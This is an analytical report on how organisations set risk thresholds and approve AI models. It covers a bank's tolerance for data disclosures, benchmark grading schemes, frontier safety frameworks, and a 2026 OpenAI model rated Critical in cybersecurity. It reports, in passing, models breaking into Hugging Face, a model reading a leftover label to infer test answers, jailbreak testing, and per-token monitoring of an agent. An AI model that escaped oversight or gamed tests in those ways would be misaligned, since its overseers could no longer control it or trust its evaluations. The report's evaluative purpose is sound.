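*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) defended relative grades for an earlier test version. A result such as "5% unsafe" does not alone show whether the risk is high or low, and the working group found too little evidence about harm to set absolute limits for every grade. It also considered ranking models against each other, but ranks would penalise a safe model in a strong field. A reference model at least shows what developers can achieve, and it allows a different standard for each hazard. However, those standards came from how the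 reference models happened to perform. The reference rate for that version was 0.3% for weapons of mass destruction and 3.0% for sex-related crimes, so a "moderate" grade allowed ten times as many unsafe answers about sex-related crimes, although nobody had decided that those answers were a tenth as bad.

The test version gave each model the lowest of its seven hazard grades as its overall grade, to avoid overstating its safety. Five of the 13 models were rated high risk overall, though only three were high risk in every category. Version 1.0 instead bases the overall grade on all responses pooled together. Suppose a model commits violations in 10% of responses for one hazard and in none for the other 11, each hazard has the same number of prompts, and the reference rate is 1% throughout. The model's overall rate is 0.83%, which earns a Good, while its rate for the one hazard is ten times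 the reference and earns a Poor. MLCommons also publishes the hazard grades, but a buyer who looks only at the overall grade would miss the failure.

Relative grades also don't fully cancel out a judge's mistakes. AILuminate's automatic judge is tuned to miss few violations, so it raises many false alarms. *AILuminate* argues that the reference system's score has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. But false alarms that are equally common for both systems pull the ratio of their violation rates towards 1. If the reference system gave the same investment answers as model B, the ratio of A's rate to the reference's would be about 1.7 on the judge's raw flags, which earns a Fair, but 3 after correction, which is on the border of Poor.

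The bank could not use the specialised-advice grade for its own rule, because that category counts financial advice as a violation only if it lacks a disclaimer.

### The Pernambuco method

Quintino, Moura and Calegário (2026), in *Operationalizing Regulations into Code*, combine a weighted sum with knock-outs. They work at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, and their method is for organisations that are choosing a language model to help write software. It has five "pillars", each with a rating from 1 to 5:

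| Pillar | Weight | Cloud model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | 25% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Robustness and cybersecurity | 25% | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Data management | 20% | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Transparency and explainability | 15% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Operational maturity | 15% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Index | | 8.72 | 7.13 |

The index is twice the weighted mean of the ratings:

index = 2 × Σ (weight × rating).

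The team calls the combined score a "Weighted Risk Index", although higher scores are better. They describe its scale as 1 to 10, but a model with the lowest rating on every pillar would score 2.

A model must also meet five requirements: public technical documentation, human oversight, resistance to prompt injection (instructions planted in the input that override the system's own), a guarantee that nobody will retrain it on users' inputs, and data handling that complies with Brazil's data-protection law.

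In a pilot, the team tested a commercial cloud model and an open-source model running on local machines. Each received the 20 requests for code in the team's test protocol, PAG-LLM, which are designed to elicit security flaws, such as a password left in the program. Two people rated every answer from 1, for an unreported vulnerability, to 5, for secure code with an explanation. The local model failed on prompt injection. The cloud model processed data in a European jurisdiction without an explicit provision for Brazilian citizens' data, and the team could not resolve the problem. The knock-outs therefore ruled out both models, despite scores of 8.72 and 7.13.

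The weights had little effect on this outcome. Quintino and colleagues chose them after considering how often each kind of obligation appears in five laws and standards and how severe the penalties are. They have not yet checked the weights with independent experts. With equal weights, the cloud model would still score 8.72 and the local one 7.04. Data management is the only pillar on which the local model scores higher. If the other weights kept their proportions, the weight of data management would have to rise from 20% to about 45% before the local model had the higher overall score.

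No reasonable weighting would have exposed the prompt-injection failure either. If the robustness rating were the average of the 20 answers, raising the failed answer from 1 to 5 would add 0.2 to the rating and 0.1 to the index. The local model would then score 7.23 instead of 7.13, a difference too small for any buyer to notice.

The team says that without knock-outs, an organisation might have picked the local model because of its score of 7.13. But an organisation using only the index would have picked the cloud model, so the knock-out on data jurisdiction mattered more in this pilot.

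The pilot is too small to support much confidence in the ratings or the knock-outs. The raters settled disagreements of more than one point by consensus and did not keep their original ratings, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed. The prompt-injection knock-out uses only one scenario. A failure there shows that the model can fail, but the cloud model's single pass is almost worthless as evidence, because by the formula for a clean record it shows only that the failure rate is below 95%, at 95% confidence.

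The pilot also shows how a knock-out can become negotiable. The results list the local model's public documentation as "partial", with a cross that stands for "failed or partially met". But the note below the results gives only prompt injection as the reason the model was disqualified, and elsewhere the team says users can address partly met knock-outs with additional controls. The bank should word each knock-out as a yes-or-no question and decide before testing whether a model that fails one can still be approved with additional controls.

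### A total with a minimum for each part

In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) scores a model's investment banking work, such as a table of bond terms, from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, which include factual accuracy, evidence that a reviewer can trace and usefulness for a decision. For high-stakes regulated work, Ahuja recommends a weighted total of at least 4.0 and no dimension below 3. Both tests apply to the same results, instead of relying on separate knock-outs.

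Four models from May 2026 wrote one-page profiles of companies from their public filings. The second column of figures below uses the weights Ahuja suggests for this type of task.

| Model | Total, equal weights | Total, suggested weights | Lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 4.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.05 | 4.03 | 2.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 2.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.33 | 2.20 | 1.00 |

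With equal weights, Sonnet and Opus pass on the total but fail the minimum for usefulness, because a reviewer would have had to rework their profiles before acting on them. High marks for sourcing had hidden this weakness in the total. The total can also rule out a model that meets every minimum. On extracting terms from share offerings, Llama scored above 3 on every dimension, but its total of 3.76 was too low.

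A later passage in the paper applies the minimum only to "critical" dimensions but does not say which dimensions those are. Under that version, whether Sonnet passes depends on whether usefulness counts as critical. A bank that adopted the method would have to name the critical dimensions before it saw any scores.

Ahuja used equal weights for the main results because no plausible weighting would close the gap between Llama and the other three models. That is a good reason when comparing models, but the choice of weights matters more when there is a fixed pass mark. Opus passes the 4.0 mark with equal weights and narrowly misses it with the suggested weights.

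The choice of judge matters even more. Four language models marked all the work, and GPT-5.5 scored it about 0.7 points lower on average than Sonnet did, so a model with 4.5 from Sonnet could fall below 4.0 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the combinations of model and task almost independently, with a correlation of 0.03. All four judges put Llama last, so that finding is fairly secure. But a pass mark of 4.0 means little unless the bank also specifies the judge. Ahuja advises comparing scores only within a single judge, and has not yet compared the judges with human bankers.

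Ahuja lists several ways to choose weights for a particular use. Experts can compare the dimensions in pairs, which takes 21 comparisons for seven dimensions. A program can also derive weights from the scores, giving more weight to dimensions on which the scores vary more. That would be dangerous for a conduct policy, because if every model leaked data equally often, privacy would get no weight. Ahuja considers regression on reviewers' real decisions to accept or reject a model's work the most rigorous method. The resulting weights would reflect what reviewers care about in practice, so anything they habitually overlook would get little weight.

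*AI Deployment Authorisation* rates a system from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions. For high-risk uses, its default rule authorises deployment only if every rating reaches its own threshold, instead of using a total score. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each rating's confidence interval must also reach the threshold, to prevent a system from passing because of a lucky sample. With separate thresholds, judging a system by its worst result means rejecting it if it misses any threshold, so the ratings no longer need a common scale. The proposal allows a weighted sum for low-risk administrative uses.

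The rule's definitions need repair before anyone could apply it. It defines "risk" as the expected probability and severity of harm, and "externality" as the size of the effects on third parties, yet it requires both ratings to be above a threshold. Taken literally, the rule would reject a system because its risk or externality was too low. Both scales are presumably meant to run the other way, with 100 for the safest system, but a machine-readable standard has to specify this.

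### A knock-out for disclosures

Suppose the bank rejects any model confirmed to have disclosed another customer's data. Human readers found eight such disclosures in model B's answers and none in model A's, so the bank rejects B regardless of the severity weight it gives disclosures.

Only confirmed disclosures should trigger a knock-out, because a judge that wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers would flag about 20 in 1,000 tests of a model that never leaks. If the judge is a language model, people need to check every answer it flags and a sample of those it passes.

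The number of tests also affects whether a model passes. A model that discloses data in 0.1% of relevant conversations has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests but almost no chance of passing 10,000. "No disclosures" is therefore a stricter rule for a bank that runs more tests, and a department could help a model it favours pass by running fewer. The bank should fix the number of tests in advance, or base the knock-out on the upper bound of the violation rate instead of the number of violations.

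Model A has only passed the knock-out. The bank must still decide whether A's advice violations, and the risk of disclosures that 1,000 clean tests cannot rule out, are within its risk tolerance. It may end up with no model, as in the Brazilian pilot.

B's rejection applies to the system as the bank tested it, with other customers' records planted in the material the model received. If the bank changed the software so that B received only the logged-in customer's records, it would have a different system. The bank could test that system from the beginning, including the new access control, without weakening the rule.

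The bank should keep its list of knock-outs short, because even a good model can fail one by mistake, for example when a reader misjudges an ambiguous answer. If each of 20 knock-outs wrongly rejects a good model 2% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about a third of good models will fail at least one. Staff who see this will start to grant exceptions. Disclosure of customers' data is a good knock-out because one case can do serious harm and readers can usually agree on whether it happened. An implied investment recommendation is a poor one because a single case usually does little damage and is harder to judge.

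### One number or a profile

*AILuminate* gives each system a single top-level grade so that non-technical people can answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy it. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme that aims to go further by condensing benchmark results into a "risk label" for company boards and procurement staff. The programme's backers include Google and Microsoft, whose models AILuminate grades.

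A better argument for a single score is that someone has to weigh the results against one another anyway. If the bank writes down its formula before testing, everyone can see how much a disclosure counts and object to that weight. A committee that receives 40 separate results can weight them to favour the model it already prefers, without stating the weights.

One argument for a profile, meaning the separate results side by side, is that it helps the bank decide what to do after a failure. The bank can't tell from a score of 2,055 whether to restrict B's access to records or rewrite its instructions about investments. A supplier that knows the weights can also raise its total by improving whichever criterion is easiest to fix and leaving the dangerous one alone. *AI Deployment Authorisation* compares this to an aircraft that is mechanically sound but grounded because its documents are not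 in order. Averaging its mechanical and paperwork ratings would not help the inspector.

These arguments support different uses of the same results. The bank can apply its knock-outs first, use the risk score to compare the remaining models, and attach the profile to both. For A, the profile would list no confirmed disclosures in 1,000 tests (upper bound 0.3%) and an advice rate of 3.4% (interval 0.2% to 5.9%). It would also give the exposure and severity weight behind each part of the 1,364 points. The second bank, with its large share-dealing business, could then substitute its own exposure and calculate its own score, which it could not do from the 1,364 alone.

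## Setting the threshold for approval

Model A has passed the bank's knock-out, but the bank has not yet decided how many disclosures it will accept. Premise 5 is that the approval threshold reflects a justified tolerance.

Suppose the bank will accept a residual risk of at most ten disclosures of another customer's data a year. That is its risk tolerance, and the threshold is the violation rate that corresponds to it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) instead use "risk threshold" to mean a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and note that the US standards agency NIST calls this limit a "risk tolerance".

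### From ten disclosures a year to 3,000 tests

The bank expects 10,000 conversations a year that involve another customer's data, so ten disclosures a year correspond to a violation rate of 0.1%. By the rule of three, a model must pass about 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, independent tests without a failure before the bank can be 95% confident that its rate is below that. Model A passed all 1,000 of its tests, but this shows only that its rate is below 0.3%, which could mean up to 30 disclosures a year. A has not failed, but the bank needs another 2,000 clean tests to approve it on this basis. More variants of the same templates would count for less because they are not fully independent.

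The threshold depends on exactly how the bank words its tolerance. A model with a rate of exactly 0.1% would average ten disclosures a year, but it would exceed ten in about 42% of years. If the bank wants no more than ten in 19 years out of 20, the average has to be about 6.2, which lowers the threshold to 0.062% and raises the number of clean tests to about 4,900. The threshold also depends on exposure. If the true number of privacy conversations were 18,000, the top of the bank's interval, even an average of ten disclosures a year would require about 5,400 clean tests.

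An organisation also has to decide whether a tolerance covers each risk or system separately or all of them together. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced them with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three. The separate limits had added up to 90 in a million, so the total barely changed. A bank that allows each of its 20 assistants ten disclosures a year has accepted 200 a year, even if it never set an overall limit.

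### Approving bad models and rejecting good ones

If the bank requires 3,000 tests without a failure, a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of approval. But a model with a failure rate of 0.03%, well within the tolerance, has a 59% chance of rejection. The bank can reduce that chance by running more tests and allowing a few failures. In every row below, a model with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of approval.

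| Disclosures allowed | Tests | Chance of rejecting a model at 0.03% | Chance of rejecting a model at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 59% | 26% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 42% | 8% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 29% | 3% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 21% | 1% |

To use any row but the first, the bank would have to base its knock-out on the upper bound of the violation rate rather than on a single confirmed disclosure. It must also choose the row before testing. If it planned 3,000 tests but extended the run to 4,750 after seeing one disclosure, the chance of approving a model with a true violation rate of 0.1% would rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

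Balancing the two errors requires a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety the more serious and irreversible the harm. This suits disclosures, because nobody can take back an address once a stranger has read it. Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A bank could similarly set a much lower limit for a fault that exposes a thousand customers at once than for a thousand separate disclosures.

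### Where the number ten could come from

The law seldom sets a numerical threshold. The EU AI Act, for example, requires only that the residual risk of a high-risk system is "judged to be acceptable". Nuclear safety in the UK does have numerical limits. A risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth, a principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

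The bank could apply that principle. Suppose a filter costing £2,000 a year would prevent five disclosures, each costing customers and the bank a combined £1,000. The bank should buy the filter even if the model already meets the threshold.

Precedents from other industries are a limited guide to setting the threshold. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. An organisation that can pick any precedent in that range can justify almost any tolerance.

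Comparing the model with the process it replaces is more useful. Ziosi and colleagues cite a rule of this kind from European transport regulation, known by its French acronym GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. Suppose the bank's records show that staff made 12 disclosures last year in a similar number of conversations. A tolerance of ten would then require a slight improvement. But the records include only the disclosures that somebody noticed, whereas people read all of A's privacy answers. For a fair comparison, the bank could ask test callers to put the same privacy prompts to its staff.

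The last approach is to weigh costs against benefits. If the assistant saved the bank £400,000 a year and each disclosure cost £1,000, the savings would offset 400 disclosures a year. This calculation subtracts customers' losses from the bank's savings, although customers receive none of those savings. Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it doesn't account well for harms that are hard to quantify.

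### Who may set a tolerance

The bank keeps the savings while its customers bear much of the harm. This objection applies with more force to frontier developers, whose models could harm people who have never used them. In a short commentary, *The Threshold Problem*, Freese (2026) concludes that "deciding what risk other people must live with is political", and points out that the person who judges a risk acceptable may have billions invested in going ahead.

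Koessler and colleagues largely agree. They argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits on harm to outsiders. They support companies setting limits in the meantime because companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, and a limit written down in advance at least makes that choice visible. It also prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. They warn that a company with a fixed limit has a reason to produce low risk estimates, so somebody independent has to check them.

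Another reply is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove that it was careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Strict liability suits the bank fairly well, because the bank can usually afford to repay its customers' losses, but it is poorly suited to a catastrophe because no company can pay out more than it owns.

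A third possibility is to give the people at risk a say. The US nuclear regulator consulted the public when it set its safety goals, and some researchers have proposed panels of affected groups for AI. A sensible minimum for the bank would be to take the decision away from the department that wants the assistant, put customers' representatives on the panel that sets the tolerance, and publish the tolerance. These steps would not give the bank a regulator's authority, but customers who know that the tolerance is ten disclosures a year can object to it or move their accounts elsewhere.

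### What frontier developers have committed to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI checked whether developers state how much risk they accept in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). SaferAI rates AI companies' risk management. The researchers assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One of two researchers gave each company an initial score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

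Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

xAI and OpenAI scored low partly because each named a level of harm without giving the probability it would accept. xAI's level was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI's was higher. Similarly, a bank could not derive a violation rate from a policy against "serious data breaches". No company documented how it set its tolerance, and none scored above 10% on measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit of 1% on the share of bypass attempts that succeed.

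The scores measure what companies promise in one kind of document, so a careless company with a well-written framework would outscore a careful one that publishes little. The weights and scores also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The finding on tolerances depends less on judgement, since anyone can check whether the 12 documents state a probability.

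Developers have a partial defence. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of frontier risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. But they also want companies to first define the risk they will accept and use it to help set those thresholds, a step that Stelling and colleagues found missing.

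The revised version of the assessment still scores Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the one that replaced it in February 2026. More recent reviews suggest that the gap has narrowed only a little:

- The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published in November of that year, found that frameworks lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that they still differed in their risk tiers, their thresholds and the buffers they leave below those thresholds.
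- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies in July, reported fuller frameworks that sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines.

Regulation may do more than criticism to make developers set measurable thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' frameworks, records that xAI's June 2026 version applies acceptance criteria to each identified risk, with a margin of security, which is closer to a tolerance than to a list of disasters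 to avoid.

### Absolute and marginal thresholds

Ten disclosures a year is an absolute threshold, because it limits the total. A marginal threshold limits only the risk that a model adds to a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four baselines in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Of the 13 developers that had published frameworks by October 2025, at least six took competitors' models into account.

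Marginal risk is worth counting because it is usually easier to measure and shows what difference a decision makes. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another model, strict safeguards on a new one may protect nobody. Stelling and colleagues also report an argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

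The case for using a competitor's model as the baseline depends on conditions that Williams and colleagues doubt are met. A terrorist must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The developer must also judge its rival's abilities and safeguards correctly, although it struggles to assess its own. The argument fails outright for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users: a bank's customers are no safer from its assistant leaking their data because a rival bank's assistant leaks data too.

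Small increases also accumulate. Suppose the bank accepts any update whose disclosure rate is no more than 10% above the previous version's. After five updates, a rate of 0.1% could have reached 0.16%, although every update passed. Increases also add up across developers. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each add 1% risk in a month, for a total of 10%. If each company also uses the riskiest available model as its baseline, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

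*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers did not consistently say which they used. A fixed, dated baseline avoids most of the drift and keeps the advantage of measuring a difference. Developers could reasonably use such a baseline for misuse risks, where the help available elsewhere matters. For its own accidents, the bank should keep an absolute limit and use the comparison with its staff only to help choose that limit.

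### Between approval and rejection

A threshold need not decide approval by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes thresholds as points at which a model warrants closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. The Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. The second determines whether the developer can safely deploy the model with those safeguards in place. *Silent Revision* quotes a framework that used to rule out external release of a "high"-risk model. A later version of the framework allows deployment if validated safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate".

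The bank could likewise approve A *with conditions*. In A's privacy tests, the model was given other customers' records, so the 0.3% bound applies when there is something to leak. Suppose the bank requires software that withholds those records, and shows that they still reach the model in at most one in ten privacy conversations. The bound on disclosures then falls to 0.03%, or three a year, which is within the tolerance. This combined bound is guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence, because it relies on two 95% bounds. Software faults also tend to be systematic (every joint account might leak, for instance), so engineers need to inspect each route by which a record could reach the model as well as run tests.

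*Restricted use* lowers exposure instead. If A handled a random third of conversations, it would receive about 3,300 privacy questions a year and, even at the 0.3% bound, make no more than ten disclosures. The 1,000 clean tests are therefore enough for a limited launch but not a full one.

A restriction could solve the problem with investment advice too. Suppose the bank tolerates 400 advice violations a year in 40,000 conversations, or 1%. A's estimated rate is 3.4%, and the top of its interval is 5.9%. If the system passed nine in ten of those conversations to licensed advisers, A would handle 4,000 and, even at 5.9%, would produce 236 violations. The bank would have to test this arrangement, because the questions that still reach A may be the ambiguous ones it handles worst.

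A *time-limited waiver*, by contrast, allows use before the model has met the threshold. Four months of full service would expose A to as many privacy questions as a year at one-third volume. The bank could therefore grant a four-month waiver and still expect no more than ten disclosures, but this would use up the whole year's tolerance. The waiver should state who accepted the risk, why the bank could not wait, and when the assistant switches off unless someone approves it again. Three such waivers in a row would cover a full year and allow up to 30 disclosures, so the bank should not renew one until A has passed the missing 2,000 tests.

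## How frontier developers approve models without a single score

The bank can turn ten disclosures a year into a violation rate because it can count disclosures, but a frontier developer that fears its model will help someone attack a power grid has no annual count and cannot stage the attack to see what happens. The leading developers therefore approve models without relying on a single risk score. They assign a model to a capability level, which determines the safeguards it needs, and then argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers call this argument a *safety case* when it sets out the evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

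The six premises behind a certificate still apply. For example, the developer's tests must measure what they are supposed to measure, and someone must decide how much risk to accept. But the developer uses judgement instead of a formula to convert test results into risks, combine them and compare the overall risk with its tolerance.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

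OpenAI first decides which capabilities to track. A capability qualifies if it is measurable and could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three categories that qualify are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also studies several others, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, but sets no thresholds for them.

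Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and *Critical* if it opens a route without precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

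A model then goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a level. They try to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals.
2. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has reached a level, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
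3. If the model has reached a level, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk.
4. The group recommends deployment, further evaluation or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

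In the second step, OpenAI considers the indicative thresholds but also relies on "holistic judgment", so it matters who decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, usually makes the final decision, and may decide without the group. The group probably has the expertise for what US bank regulators call effective challenge, but it is not independent of the executives it advises.

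The framework's other weakness is its vague standard for safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 clearly better than version 1, but objected that it generally doesn't specify a level of assurance for safeguards, so it isn't much of a commitment. The objection is sound, because nobody could have worked out that model A needed 3,000 clean tests if the bank's policy had required disclosures to be "sufficiently rare".

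OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This is a marginal threshold with a competitor's model as the baseline, though the conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements.

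### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights, and paused only the activities that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent during training, evaluation and use.

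In 2025 OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not written the missing standard, so outsiders had nothing to check the new controls against. OpenAI could defend this by saying that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical and was specifying the controls as it went. A rule to halt until a standard exists is a weak constraint if the company can write the standard whenever it wants to resume.

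For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links this pause to other OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face in July, not to the finding of 7 August. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The system pages staff about the most serious alarms, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored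 models.

This monitoring had not been running on the model that broke out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any system that matches safeguards to estimated capability has this weakness, because underestimating a model leaves it with too few safeguards.

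On 1 September, 25 days after raising the possibility, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. In the same announcement, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

### How test results became levels

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. Of these ratings, the one for biology and chemistry relies most visibly on scores. OpenAI used four tests of whether a model can help with laboratory work, which is a likely obstacle for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon.

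| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refuses some of these questions, which could hide what it knows, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound. On the test of hands-on knowledge, this raises Astra's score from 38 to 54 out of 60, which moves it from below the threshold to above it. Leaving out the refused questions would also put Astra above the threshold, with 38 out of 44, or 86%.

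Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. It did so even though it suspects that two of the tests are saturated, meaning that models now do so well on them that the results no longer distinguish between models. No published formula turns three passes out of four into High, so readers cannot tell whether two would have been enough.

The thresholds are based on human performance. Three are set at about the score of an expert who does better than 80% of their peers, and the threshold for hands-on knowledge is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. Passing them shows that Astra can answer such questions about as well as good experts, but not whether a novice could make a weapon with its help. OpenAI says that laboratory studies may still change its conclusion. The bank derived its 0.1% threshold from the number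 of disclosures it would tolerate, whereas the 54% threshold on laboratory protocols does not correspond to any stated number of attacks.

OpenAI ran four other tests for the Critical level in biology, and Astra fell short on all of them. On one, predicting how mutations affect a protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI acknowledges that such thresholds are hard to set. For three of the four, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

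Three of these tests were new and replaced two older ones. Astra also scored far below the thresholds on the older tests, with 0% against a threshold of 30% on one and 11% against 90% on the other, which suggests that the new tests were not chosen to suit the model. OpenAI had a good reason to drop the test on which Astra scored zero, because some versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from a label left in the test environment.

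In cybersecurity, automated scores were less informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that Astra had memorised some of the flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled.

OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra try to attack a real browser and operating system without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

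Irregular, an outside security firm, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". One could argue that a browser and an operating system are not many, and that Irregular's result counts against the rating. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a company in more of a hurry could have settled on High under the same definition, and no calculation would have shown that rating to be wrong.

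### The argument for releasing a Critical model

A Critical rating does not prevent release, but OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards covered the risk of a malicious person using Astra for an attack and the risk of Astra taking harmful actions nobody had authorised.

OpenAI relied partly on refusals to protect against malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests on a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added protections against them.

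It also relied on controlling access. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit. For security professionals approved for a programme called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. The model still has the capability, so much of the safety case depends on who can use it.

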